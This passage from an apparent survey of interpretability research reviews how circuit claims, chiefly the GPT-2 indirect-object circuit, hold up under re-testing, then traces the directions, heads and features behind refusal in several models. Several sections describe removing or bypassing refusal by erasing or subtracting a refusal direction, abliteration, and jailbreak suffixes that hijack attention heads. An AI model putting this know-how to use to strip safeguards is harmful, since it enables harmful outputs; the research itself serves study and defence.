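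Hadley would like developers to build refusal so deeply into a model that removing it would destroy the abilities that made the model worth stealing. When Abu Shairah and colleagues abliterated the Llama model with long refusals, it lost 4.6 points on MMLU and still refused most harmful requests. That is a step toward that goal, but the loss is small, and nobody has shown that such a model would keep refusing after an attacker fine-tuned it.

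## How circuit claims are tested and what re-testing found

A claim about a circuit has more parts than a claim about a refusal direction. Anyone who proposes a circuit claims that certain components carry out a task, that each has a particular role, and that the rest of the model contributes little. Researchers have re-tested the circuit for identifying indirect objects in GPT-2 small more than any other circuit in a language model. They confirmed that its components matter much more than randomly chosen ones, but also found that its score depends heavily on how it is tested and that standard methods can produce very different circuits for the same task.

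### The circuit for indirect objects

Wang and colleagues tested GPT-2 small on unfinished sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the missing indirect object is "Mary". They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. They measured the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the right name minus its score for the wrong one. This difference averaged 3.56 over 100,000 sentences. The right name scored higher in 99.3 per cent of them, though its average probability was only 49 per cent, since other words can also follow "to".

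A simple way to solve the task is to find the names, drop the one that appears twice, and output the one that remains. Wang and colleagues claim that attention heads in the model carry out this procedure. The "S" in "S-inhibition" stands for the subject, here John.

| Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|
| Duplicate-token heads | At the second "John", detect that the name has appeared before and record where |
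| Previous-token heads | Copy information about the first "John" to the token after it |
| Induction heads | At the second "John", use that copied information to locate the first one |
| S-inhibition heads | At the last token, steer the name-movers' attention away from "John" |
| Name-mover heads | At the last token, attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name-mover heads | Lower the score of the name they attend to |
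| Backup name-mover heads | Take over if the name-movers are missing |

The researchers found these heads by working backwards from the output with a method called path patching. They ran the model on a normal sentence, but replaced what one component received from one earlier head with that head's output on a sentence with three unrelated names. If the logit difference fell sharply, that connection mattered. They first tested connections to the final output and found three name-movers in layers 9 and 10. They then tested connections to those three heads, found four S-inhibition heads in layers 7 and 8, and continued back towards the input in the same way.

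Wang and colleagues also tested some of the roles separately. A name-mover head should copy whatever name it attends to. When they simulated perfect attention to a name, that name was among the head's top five output tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head. There is less evidence for the duplicate-token and induction heads, because they did not have time for some of the checks they thought necessary.

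The explanation can also be tested by repeating both names, which should confuse the model if it relies on spotting the repeated one. Wang and colleagues inserted "Mary had a good day" before the sentence in which John gives Mary something, and the model favoured the wrong name in 23 per cent of cases, up from 0.7 per cent. When they added an extra mention of John instead, the error rate fell to 0.4 per cent. This is good evidence that the model detects duplicates, although someone could have guessed this weakness without knowing the circuit.

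### Replacing everything outside the circuit

To test whether the circuit is enough for the task, an experimenter has to switch off the other heads. Setting their outputs to zero is crude, because later components may depend on those outputs having their usual average values. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaced the output of each head outside the circuit with its average over sentences from the same template that contained three unrelated names. This average keeps what the sentences share, such as the fact that a name comes next, but loses information about which name appeared twice.

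They did this separately at each token, so a head can belong to the circuit at one token and not at another. The circuit contains 1.1 per cent of the model's combinations of head and token position. They left the MLPs running as normal. The model cannot do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit describes only what the attention heads contribute.

Faithfulness measures how well the circuit reproduces the full model's behaviour under such a replacement. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a shared benchmark for interpretability methods, define it as

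$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $m$ is a measure such as the logit difference, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the model with everything outside the circuit replaced, and $\varnothing$ is the model with everything replaced. Suppose that the logit difference is 4 for the full model, 1 with everything replaced, and 3.4 for the circuit. Then

$$f = \frac{3.4 - 1}{4 - 1} = 0.8.$$

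The result can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. If the circuit leaves out heads that work against the right answer, its logit difference might be 4.3, and $f$ would be 1.1. If the circuit does worse than the fully ablated model, with a logit difference of 0.7, $f$ is −0.1.

Wang and colleagues used a simpler version without the term for the empty circuit. Their circuit's average logit difference was 3.10, which is 87 per cent of the full model's 3.56.

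### What a high score can miss

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name-movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, because the backup heads took over. They had expected the model to fail. They suspect that the backup behaviour results from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network so that it learns not to depend on any one of them.

Backup heads make faithfulness a poor test of whether a circuit is complete. Wang and colleagues tried a smaller circuit without them or the negative name-movers, and its logit difference was within 0.1 of the full model's. By that measure it was more faithful than their own circuit, even though it left out heads that the model can use for the task.

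They therefore added a second test. For any set $K$ of heads in the circuit, they removed $K$ from both the circuit and the full model, and compared the average logit differences $F$ that remained:

$$\big|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)\big|.$$

If the circuit includes everything the model uses, this gap should be small for every choice of $K$. There are too many sets to test them all. Random sets and whole classes of heads gave small gaps, but a search that added heads to $K$ one at a time to maximise the gap found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original logit difference. The circuit and the model can therefore behave very differently when certain heads are removed. The sets that produced these large gaps contained heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues could not say what the sets had in common.

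Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turned requirements of this kind into formal statistical tests. The first, equivalence, requires the circuit and the full model to outperform each other about equally often. In practice, the circuit had to do better on between 40 and 60 per cent of inputs. The second, independence, requires that once the circuit is removed, the rest of the model's performance on an input is unrelated to the full model's performance on it. The third, minimality, requires every connection in the circuit to matter more than connections on randomly added paths.

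| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two compiled circuits | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Continuing a repeated sequence | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Completing Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect objects | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Choosing a later year | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Researchers made the compiled circuits by translating programs directly into a transformer's weights, so the correct circuit is known. The last task is to complete text such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a number above 32. The circuits for this task and the indirect-object task come from GPT-2 small, while the two circuits that passed at least one test come from toy transformers.

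Failing the equivalence test is not very damaging, because a circuit that recovered 99 per cent of the logit difference on every sentence would still score below the model each time and fail. The minimality results are more useful because they show how much of a circuit is unnecessary. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20 per cent of the connections in the indirect-object circuit, and about half of those in the circuit for years, without making either circuit less faithful. Passing the equivalence or independence test is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it means only that the test found no violation, and Shi and colleagues did not measure how often the tests would miss one.

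### Choices that change the score

Measuring faithfulness requires at least seven choices. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) lists them and compares seven earlier studies, no two of which made all the same choices.

| Choice | Options |
|---|---|
| Size of the components | Layers, attention heads, neurons |
| What to replace | A component's whole output, only what one later component receives from it, or a whole path through the model |
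| Replacement value | Zero, noise, an average, or the activation from another prompt |
| Token positions | All of them, or only those the circuit leaves out |
| Direction | Damage a normal run, or repair a damaged one |
| Target | The circuit, or everything outside it |
| Measure | Logit difference, accuracy, or a comparison of all output probabilities |

Miller and colleagues then varied several of these choices for the indirect-object circuit. Replacing individual connections instead of whole outputs raised the median score well above 100 per cent. This is a problem for the original claim, because the circuit is a set of connections and replacing them individually tests it most directly. Using activations from other prompts instead of averages lowered the scores, and so did making replacements at every token position. Across all combinations, scores ranged from below 0 to above 100 per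 cent, compared with the published 87.

A circuit's score even depends on whether you average over sentences before or after calculating percentages. Suppose the model's logit difference is 4 and the circuit's is 3 on one sentence, and they are 1 and 1.5 on another. Averaging first gives 2.25 out of 2.5, or 90 per cent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence first gives 75 and 150 per cent, which average 112.5. Miller and colleagues found the same effect in real data, where the circuit scored tens of thousands of per cent on some sentences. When the model gives two names nearly equal logits, the difference is close to zero, and dividing by it produces enormous percentages. The outliers are therefore partly an artefact, but the typical spread between sentences was also wide, and the circuit matched the model much better on average than on individual sentences.

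Some disagreements between analysts arise because they define a circuit differently. Miller and colleagues illustrate this with a compiled transformer that computes the fraction of characters so far that are x. One of its connections carries only the position of each token. Position is the same in every prompt, so replacing this signal with the one from another prompt changes nothing, and the connection seems unnecessary. If the signal is replaced with zeros, the position information is lost and the connection seems essential. An earlier study tested three automatic search methods that used activations from other prompts, but it judged them against the circuit defined by replacement with zeros, so they appeared to make mistakes. When Miller and colleagues used matching definitions, all three methods recovered the correct circuit perfectly on both compiled models tested.

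The same applies to GPT-2 small, where researchers can use zero ablation to study how the model decides to output a name at all, or mean ablation to study how it decides which name. Both questions are reasonable, and they have different circuits as answers. This defends circuit research against the charge that its results are arbitrary, but it also means that nobody can judge a circuit claim without knowing the exact intervention behind it. The study covered three published circuits and two compiled models.

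### Higher scores for worse circuits

Automatic search methods also use faithfulness to choose between candidate circuits. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (October 2026), Geng, Zhang and colleagues tested whether the circuit with the higher score is the better one. They ran four search methods on four tasks, including identifying indirect objects, in small pretrained models, and compared pairs of circuits of the same size from the same method. The score measured how closely a circuit's output probabilities matched the model's on 100 prompts. They counted a circuit as better if it reproduced more of the model's answers on another 100 prompts (or, in the task about years, gave more valid answers).

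Across the four search methods, the worse circuit had the higher score in 13.2 to 24.4 per cent of pairs. In these cases it was worse by only about one or two percentage points on average. Each prompt was run with three different sets of replacement activations, so in a task with one answer per prompt, one percentage point is 3 answers out of 300. Some of the reversals may therefore be noise. Others may come from the difference between the two measures, because probabilities can change a lot without changing the top answer.

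Errors were much larger when the score came from zero ablation. In one experiment, Geng and colleagues randomly changed the published years circuit and compared the resulting circuits in pairs. The worse circuit scored higher in 53.4 per cent of the pairs, and it was worse by 25.5 points on average. Choosing the circuit with the higher score was therefore about as reliable as choosing at random.

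Geng and colleagues attribute the reversals to what they call context distortion. Components inside the circuit still take input from components outside it, and the replaced signals may be unlike any they normally receive. A circuit can score well because it happens to work with these unusual inputs. To test this, they selected 100 reversals that persisted on new prompts and restored some of the model's original signals. In 96 cases, they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, and the correction also held on new prompts.

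This supports their explanation, but they tried up to 50 sets of signals per case, so some of the successes could be due to chance. The restored signals may also have carried information that the circuit could not have computed itself. The experiment does not show which circuit is closer to the mechanism the intact model uses, because their test of the better circuit also replaces everything outside it.

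### Several circuits for one behaviour

If two circuits reproduce a behaviour equally well, researchers cannot use faithfulness to choose between them. Checking every possible circuit is feasible in a tiny model, but not in a large one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. A network can get the same answers through several different sets of intermediate steps. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, check whether only the second is 1, and accept either.

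Méloux and colleagues tested every circuit in the network by deleting everything else, and found 85 that made no errors. They then tried to interpret the neurons in each circuit as logical operations such as "and" and "or". On average, a circuit had 535.8 interpretations that were consistent with its activations. They also started with two possible procedures and looked for places where the network might carry them out. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each procedure.

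The problem grew with the size of the network. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of interpreted circuits rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logical functions at once reduced the number, but only up to about four functions. In a larger network that classified handwritten digits as zeros or ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

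The counts exaggerate the disagreement somewhat, because two circuits count as different even if only one connection differs. The networks are also extremely simple. A language model must use its components for a huge number of tasks, which could leave fewer ways to explain any one of them. Méloux and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to large models, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears with size should show why. They also question whether an explanation has to be unique. If the aim is to predict or control a model, as it is with steering vectors, several working explanations may be good enough.

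*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, August 2026) measured how much the circuits found in GPT-2 small for the indirect-object task vary with the analyst's choices. The motivation was the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. A circuit would be poor documentation if a second competent analyst would have found a different one. Mahale fixed the plan in advance and varied seven choices, including the search method, the replacement value and the measure, using only options from published software.

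Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. A fixed program summarised each circuit in a short statement of which layers it mostly used (early, middle or late) and how many components it involved. Two randomly chosen analyses gave different statements 73.2 per cent of the time. The most common statement, from 41.1 per cent of the analyses, was that the behaviour came from many components mainly in early layers. The next most common, from 28.5 per cent, was that it came from a few components mainly in late layers. The median pair of circuits shared only 4 per cent of their combined connections.

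Circuit size accounts for much of the disagreement. About a third of the circuits had 10 connections, and more than a quarter had 10,000. If a circuit with 10 connections lies entirely inside one with 10,000, they still share only 0.1 per cent of their combined connections, so two circuits can have very low overlap without conflicting. When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size, the statements differed in about 27 per cent of pairs. No single analytic choice had as much influence. The most effective change to one, making every analyst use the same measure, would lower the rate only from 73.2 to 59.4 per cent.

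The 27 per cent average is too favourable to the circuits because it is lowered by the largest ones, which include so much of the model that they all produce the same statement. Among circuits with 10 to 2,000 connections, the rate was between 34 and 58 per cent, depending on size.

Mahale's claim that "early layers" and "late layers" are contradictory explanations seems too strong, because in the published circuit earlier heads detect the repeated name and later heads output the other one. One search could have found more of the early part of this mechanism, and another more of the late part. Another objection is that some of these circuits hardly perform the task. Their accuracy ranged from 51 to 95 per cent depending on size, and guessing between two names gives 50. An analyst who checked accuracy would not offer the least accurate circuits as explanations.

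But other evidence suggests that the circuits don't all capture the same mechanism. Circuits of the same size tended to get about the same share of sentences right, but the sentences they got right overlapped hardly more than chance would predict. If the circuits were interchangeable versions of one mechanism, they should have succeeded and failed on the same sentences. The study covers one model and one task. Mahale planned to repeat it on a second small model, Pythia 160M, but had not yet done so.

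### Comparisons with random circuits

A circuit can fail strict tests without being arbitrary. The indirect-object circuit failed all three of Shi and colleagues' tests, but it was significantly more faithful than random circuits that contained 90 per cent of the model.

Mahale's automatically discovered circuits were also more consistent than random circuits of matching sizes. The discovered circuits led to different statements in 27 per cent of pairs, compared with 42 per cent for the random ones. The comparison is most informative for small circuits, because a random circuit with 1,000 connections touches every component in the model and always leads to the same statement. With 10 to 200 connections, the rates were 34 to 58 per cent for discovered circuits and 64 to 73 per cent for random ones.

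The strongest evidence for the published circuit comes from Geng and colleagues. They replaced everything outside the circuit with activations from other prompts, and the circuit gave the same answer as the full model on new sentences 99 per cent of the time. They then swapped some of the circuit's 963 connections for random ones from the rest of the model, keeping its size the same.

| Connections exchanged (%) | Average agreement with the full model (%) |
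|---|---|
| 0 | 99.0 |
| 5 | 94.7 |
| 10 | 87.0 |
| 20 | 66.2 |
| 50 | 53.0 |

If the choice of connections had been arbitrary, exchanging a fifth of them would have made little difference. This result is compatible with the finding that a fifth of the circuit is superfluous, because Shi and colleagues removed the least important connections first, while Geng and colleagues chose connections at random. The published circuit also did better than automatically discovered circuits of the same size, which averaged between 85.6 and 98.1 per cent depending on the search method.

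The 99 per cent is also consistent with the original score of 87 per cent, because a circuit can favour the right name by a smaller margin than the model does and still give the same answer. Agreement on answers is an easier standard, and the test used sentences with the names in only one order. Among other published circuits, the one for Python documentation agreed with its model only 34 per cent of the time, and one that completes acronyms agreed 87.7 per cent of the time.

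### Longer training and larger models

Most of this evidence comes from finished models with little more than 100 million parameters. In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale*, Tigges, Hanna and colleagues (2024) looked for circuits for four simple tasks in Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Pythia's developers had published copies of each model saved at many points during training. The attention heads needed for the indirect-object task appeared at a similar stage in models of every size, after roughly 2 to 8 billion tokens of training.

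Individual heads sometimes lost their roles during training. One name-mover in the 160-million-parameter model took up its role after about 4 billion tokens and lost it after about 30 billion, but other heads compensated and the model's performance stayed stable. Tigges and colleagues also tested whether the model kept using the same overall procedure despite such changes. For each of the procedure's three steps, they knocked out the heads that were supposed to perform it and compared the damage with that from knocking out every head that could have affected the step. The first group generally accounted for more than half of the damage, and for more than 70 per cent in the final step, where the model picks the name. These shares changed little during training and were also high in the larger models.

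So the description of the procedure generalises better than the list of heads, though the procedure also varied somewhat. The 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads, and heads that lower the score of repeated names helped the Pythia models, whereas the corresponding heads in GPT-2 small work against the right answer. Tigges and colleagues also favoured the known explanation by looking for the types of head that earlier work had described, so they might not have noticed if a model solved the task partly in an unfamiliar way. They caution that their results come from one family of models and from tasks easy enough for small models, and that harder tasks may allow a greater variety of procedures.

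The shared benchmark extends the evidence to models with up to 8 billion parameters. Mueller and colleagues wanted a way to compare search methods that did not depend on one arbitrary circuit size. They have each method produce circuits that contain from 0.1 to 100 per cent of the model's connections, and they compute

$$\int_0^1 \big|1 - f(C_k)\big|\,dk,$$

where $C_k$ is the circuit with a share $k$ of the connections and $f$ is its faithfulness. A score of 0 means that the circuits matched the model at every size. The table gives scores in Llama 3.1 8B for random circuits and for EAP-IG, the method that did best overall. EAP-IG estimates the importance of each connection from gradients, which is much faster than testing the connections one by one.

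| Task | Random circuits | EAP-IG |
|---|---|---|
| Indirect objects | 0.74 | 0.01 |
| Two-digit arithmetic | 0.75 | 0.00 |
| Multiple choice, with the answer in the prompt | 0.74 | 0.14 |
| Easier school science questions | 0.74 | 0.11 |
| Harder school science questions | 0.74 | 0.22 |

Search methods clearly find something real in a model many times the size of GPT-2 small. But the scores are worse on more realistic tasks, and even a good (low) score does not prove that a small circuit is enough. Circuits with less than a tenth of the model's connections account for only a tenth of the range the formula covers, so a method can score well mainly through large circuits that nobody could interpret. The benchmark also uses one type of replacement for all its tests, which makes the methods comparable, but they might rank differently with another type.

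Mueller and colleagues included one small model with a known circuit for indirect objects, so they could check directly whether a method ranked the right connections above the others. Two versions of EAP-IG scored 0.81 and 0.71, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives 0.5. Testing each connection individually scored only 0.28, although it had the best faithfulness score on GPT-2 small. This method is slow, so they ran it on fewer examples, which may partly explain the low score. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a good faithfulness score as proof that a method has found the right circuit.

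A benchmark of this kind tests whether a method can locate components, but not whether it can explain what they do, which is harder. The best-known attempt to explain components in a large model is *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, a 2023 study by Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues at Google DeepMind. They examined how Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model, picks the letter of the correct option in a multiple-choice question once it has identified that option. The usual techniques still worked at this size, and the researchers identified a small set of attention heads and MLPs with a strong direct effect on the answer.

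The researchers then tried to explain the heads that promote the correct letter. These heads seemed to use a representation of an option's place in the list, such as "second item", and a heavily compressed version of them performed just as well on ordinary questions. But when the researchers replaced the labels A to D with random ones, this explanation accounted for only part of what the heads did. The study covered one narrow step of one task, and outsiders could not repeat it on the same model because DeepMind never released Chinchilla's weights.

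## Tracing the circuit behind refusal

Researchers have looked for both a direction and a circuit behind refusal, which makes refusal useful for comparing the two kinds of claim. They looked for a circuit first, and that search led them to the direction. They have since found roughly which parts of several models write the direction, but they have not found a small set of attention heads that a model needs in order to refuse.

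### Six heads in Llama 2

Arditi and Obeso (2023), in *Refusal mechanisms*, tried to explain refusal in Llama 2 7B Chat with activation patching. They wrote 16 harmful and 16 harmless requests of the form "Tell me how to make a ...", which differed only in the object, such as a bomb or a pie. They measured refusal as the logit of "Sorry" minus the logit of "Sure". They then ran the model on a harmless request, replaced some of its activations with those from a harmful one, and checked whether this difference rose.

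Overwriting the early activations at the object made the model treat the pie as a bomb, as expected. More surprisingly, overwriting the layer 9 activation of a marker token after the request made the model refuse to explain how to make a pie, so it still represented the pie but treated the request as harmful. Most of this harmfulness signal came from attention heads in layers 5 to 10, especially six of them. Overwriting the outputs of only these six produced a hesitant reply about pies without illegal ingredients, and doubling their contribution produced a full refusal.

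In the reverse test, Arditi and Obeso switched off the six heads during harmful requests, or replaced their outputs with those from harmless requests, and the model still refused strongly. The heads were therefore sufficient to cause refusal but not necessary for it.

They also averaged the difference between the heads' outputs on harmful and harmless prompts, which gave them a refusal direction. Adding it to the residual stream caused refusals, and subtracting it got the model to start answering a request about biological weapons. Subtraction probably worked where switching off the heads did not because it counteracts the refusal signal no matter which components wrote it to the residual stream.

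Adewuyi tried the same approach on Gemma 2 in *a replication of the initial experiments on the 'Refusal Mechanism'*. Steering with the heads' contribution failed in the 2-billion-parameter model and worked in the 9-billion one only when scaled up more than 26-fold. A vector for the overall difference between harmful and harmless prompts caused refusals in both models. Neither method suppressed refusal, but Adewuyi did not try directional ablation, which Wollschläger and colleagues found did suppress it in both models. The direction thus carried over to Gemma better than the heads did.

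### Heads that write to the direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues worked backwards from the direction. The residual stream is a sum, so its component along the refusal direction $r$ is also a sum:

$$r \cdot x = r \cdot x_0 + \sum_h r \cdot a_h + \sum_l r \cdot m_l,$$

where $x_0$ is the token's starting vector, $a_h$ the output of attention head $h$ and $m_l$ the output of the MLP in layer $l$. If the total is 10 and one head contributes 3, that head supplies 30 per cent of the signal. Arditi and colleagues calculated these contributions in Qwen 1.8B and selected the eight heads that contributed most.

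Appending a nonsense suffix that jailbreaks the model made the eight heads write much less along the refusal direction and shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. A random suffix of the same length did not have this effect. A plausible explanation is that these heads normally carry information about harm from the request to the end of the prompt, and that the jailbreak suffix disrupts this by drawing their attention away from the request.

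This analysis covered one model and one suffix, and did not test whether restoring the heads' attention would bring refusal back. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif, 2025) found a similar shift of attention in Gemma 2 2B and checked its main results in two other models. The shift is therefore better established than the role of any particular head. Neither result explains how a head detects a harmful request.

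### Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Anthropic's 2025 paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* gives the most detailed account of a refusal, using Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers trained a transcoder, a network that reproduces the output of the model's MLPs using a large dictionary of features. They then drew an attribution graph for a single prompt and output token, which shows how strongly the active features influence one another and the output. Error nodes in the graph represent what the transcoder failed to reproduce.

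In one example, a user asks for an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia. Claude refuses because the mixture gives off a toxic gas, although it will advertise either product alone. In the graph, features for the two chemicals activate features for the danger of mixing them. Those activate features for harmful requests, then for refusing, and finally for the "I" that begins Claude's usual apology. The refusal features normally suppress a separate group of features that promotes warnings.

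The researchers tested this explanation by suppressing one group of features at a time.

| Suppressed features | Claude's response |
|---|---|
| Danger of mixing the chemicals | Wrote the advertisement, with a warning later on |
| Harmful request | Wrote something closer to a public safety announcement |
| Conversation between a human and an assistant | Gave a warning immediately instead of its usual refusal |

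The three responses differ in ways that fit the graph, so general damage to the model probably doesn't explain them. But these are single responses to one prompt. Suppressing the features by two or three times their normal strength may also have put the model in a state that never occurs naturally.

They found a similar pattern on a larger scale. Features for particular harms, such as blackmail, fed into general features for harmful requests. In graphs for 200 harmful prompts, several dozen features were consistently influential when Claude refused. Dictionaries trained only on pretraining text contained very few refusal features, which suggests that the model first learns about separate harms and fine-tuning then connects them to refusal.

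*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) found related evidence in OLMo 3 7B, whose developers published copies from different stages of training. The finished model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of 0.155 with the nearest equivalent before fine-tuning. That is above chance but low, so fine-tuning must have created most of the direction.

Anthropic's researchers also studied refusals caused by missing knowledge. Claude's "can't answer" features seem to be active by default, and features for familiar names suppress them. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, Claude attributed an invented paper to a researcher whose work it had previously declined to name, as this explanation predicts. However, strengthening the "unknown name" features did not make Claude refuse a question about Michael Jordan before the intervention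 broke the model.

The April 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* describes a refusal that this method did not explain. The prompt spelled out "B O M B" and asked how to make one, and when the researchers traced the refusal backwards, they mostly reached error nodes. The incomplete graph still showed little influence from the word "make", so they predicted that Claude would also refuse if the user asked how to detect a "B O M B". It did, although it answered the same question when the word was spelled normally.

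People without access to Claude's weights can check such predictions, but they cannot redraw the graphs or repeat the interventions. The detailed account therefore depends on Anthropic's own experiments.

### Which components write the direction

Outsiders can run such tests on open models. Siu, Grant-Richards and colleagues (2026), in *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms*, looked for the attention blocks and MLPs that assemble the refusal direction in four models. They erased the direction from the outputs of all components before a chosen layer, then stopped erasing it from one component after another, starting with those that mattered least. The table shows the components from which they were still erasing it at the end. The last column compares the effect with that of erasing the direction from the residual stream at the chosen layer.

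| Model | Attention blocks | MLPs | Share of earlier components (%) | Effect retained (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 5 | 8 | 48.1 | 88.3 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 4 | 7 | 28.2 | 90.9 |
| Phi-4 Mini | 2 | 9 | 37.9 | 96.5 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 24B | 2 | 8 | 28.6 | 100.5 |

The sets were fairly stable. When Siu and colleagues broke ties at random during the search, a core of 8 to 12 components stayed the same. Erasing the direction only from components outside the set had almost no effect in Gemma and Phi, but it made 17.8 per cent of attacks succeed in Mistral and 34.6 per cent in Qwen, so the signal is more spread out in those two models.

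This is good evidence about where the direction comes from, but it is much coarser than the circuit for John and Mary, because one attention block contains many heads and the sets make up between a quarter and a half of the components before the chosen layer. The result also follows partly from arithmetic, since erasing the direction from its main sources must remove most of it. Siu and colleagues found that the attention blocks contributed most to separating harmful from harmless prompts, while the outputs of some MLPs pointed against the refusal direction.

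*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) also suggests that attention plays a role in refusal. In Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, a direction estimated from the output of an attention block worked as a defence, while one estimated from the residual stream did not. Other researchers have taken working directions from Llama 3.1 8B's residual stream, so the failure may be specific to this set-up.

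### The search for individual heads

*How Alignment Routes* (Frank, 2026) proposes a more specific circuit, in which a "gate" head in a middle layer triggers refusal and later "amplifier" heads strengthen the signal. Frank studied Chinese political censorship and refusal of harmful requests in Qwen 3 8B, Phi-4 Mini and Gemma 2 2B. In each model, knocking out the proposed gate weakened most of the later heads tested: five of six in Qwen, three of five in Phi and two of three in Gemma.

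However, the gates had small effects. Frank swapped each gate's activation between sensitive prompts and matched harmless ones, and measured how much this changed the probability of an ordinary answer. Replacing a gate's activation on a sensitive prompt with its activation on the matched harmless prompt closed only 1.1 per cent of the gap between the two prompts in Qwen, 3.4 per cent in Phi and 8.5 per cent in Gemma. Frank tested only ten of Qwen's 1,152 heads this way, so one of the others could be a stronger gate.

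People then labelled Phi's answers to harmful requests, 33 for each intervention. The model refused every time without an intervention and 32 times with the gate head ablated. Intervening on ten heads across several layers lowered the count to 8. This shows that a group of heads can control refusal in Phi, but people labelled only whether the model refused, not whether its other answers made sense. In Gemma, intervening on several groups of heads at once only reduced refusals from 30 out of 30 to 29. Frank screened nine more models for candidate heads but did not run the knockout test on them.

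*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) reports a clearer failure in Qwen 2.5 1.5B. No single head or attention layer was necessary for refusal, and ablating many at once made the model write nonsense in reply to both harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers confirmed that the ablations strongly changed the model's logits, so a software fault did not cause the negative result. They did not test the MLPs, which make up most of the components in Siu and colleagues' sets.

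Other studies disagree about how concentrated the signal is and where the important heads are. Reblitz-Richardson needed 67 heads to account for 80 per cent of the heads' output along the refusal direction. Son and colleagues found that a relatively small subset of heads carried most of the signal in three models, but they do not regard it as a complete circuit. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) places the most influential refusal heads of a reasoning model in its lower layers, whereas Frank's gates are in the middle layers. These studies used different models, prompts and measures, so one study's list of heads cannot be used to check another's.

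### Features instead of heads

An attention head can have several functions at once, so some researchers have looked for sparse autoencoder features instead. *Beyond I’m Sorry, I Can’t* describes a search in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B that starts with features close to the refusal direction and removes unnecessary ones. Ablating the remaining features made the models comply instead of refusing. These features therefore affect refusal in both models, but selecting features for their similarity to the direction may miss others that influence refusal differently.

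*C-ΔΘ* (2026) examined the output channels of the MLPs in Llama 3.1 8B. For each of five categories of harm, it selected the 20 per cent of channels that seemed most important to refusal. On average, two selections shared 57 per cent of their combined channels, while random selections of that size would share about 11 per cent. Refusals in different categories therefore seem to use many of the same components, as the shared features found by Joad and colleagues also suggest. The comparison covers only one model, and some of the shared channels may only help it write the words of a refusal.

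### What the model reads

Reblitz-Richardson used 42 pairs of matched requests to test whether refusal in OLMo 3 draws on everything the model has learned about right and wrong. Each test swapped part of the model's representation of moral content between the two requests in a pair, then measured the effect on refusal and on the model's moral judgements. Swapping more of this content had a growing effect on moral judgements, but the effect on refusal levelled off at what swapping a single harm direction could achieve. About three quarters of the input that affected refusal lay outside the moral content.

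Refusal in OLMo therefore seems to depend on a narrow signal of harm and on other, unidentified information. The same kind of test produced a different result in Llama 3.1 8B, where refusal responded to broader moral content, and was inconclusive in Qwen 2.5 7B. The information that affects refusal may depend on how developers trained the model.

There is less evidence about how later layers use the refusal signal. The clearest example, in the November edition of Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2025), uses 129 two-option multiple-choice questions. Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all of them correctly, but only 48.1 per cent when the user first stated a harmful purpose. Features for the correct answer were still active in most cases. A "refuse-and-redirect" feature seemed to interact with features for harm and stop certain attention heads from attending to the correct option. Suppressing that one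 feature raised accuracy to 93 per cent.

This experiment traces a refusal feature to a specific effect on attention, but the model gives a wrong answer rather than openly refusing. Suppressing the harm feature on the correct option did not reliably restore accuracy, so the explanation is incomplete even for this simple task.

Near the end of the network, the refusal signal may do little more than promote the first word of a refusal. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) compared a small model's refusals with its wrong answers and split the resulting direction into features after block 27. Only one feature carried the causal effect, and it promoted the opening word "As". Arditi and colleagues had excluded the last layers from their search to avoid such directions.

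In the best-supported account, attention carries information about harm from the request to the marker tokens, many attention blocks and MLPs add to the refusal direction there, and later components turn that signal into a refusal. Parts of this account have support in several models, but it is still unclear how the earlier components recognise harm, and no list of heads has been shown to work across models. Researchers can still suppress most refusals in many of these models by erasing the direction, without knowing which heads write to it.

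## Why claims about directions were easier to check than claims about circuits

Researchers test directions and circuits with the same kind of experiment, but the refusal direction was much easier to confirm than the circuit for identifying indirect objects, mostly because researchers claimed less about it. They claimed that a specific change to a model would have a specific effect. For the circuit, they also claimed that certain parts do certain jobs and that the rest of the model contributes little. Equally ambitious claims about a direction, such as what it represents or whether it is the only one, have also been hard to settle.

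### A small change with a visible result

To test a refusal direction, an experimenter erases it and counts refusals. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, express this kind of result as a necessity score:

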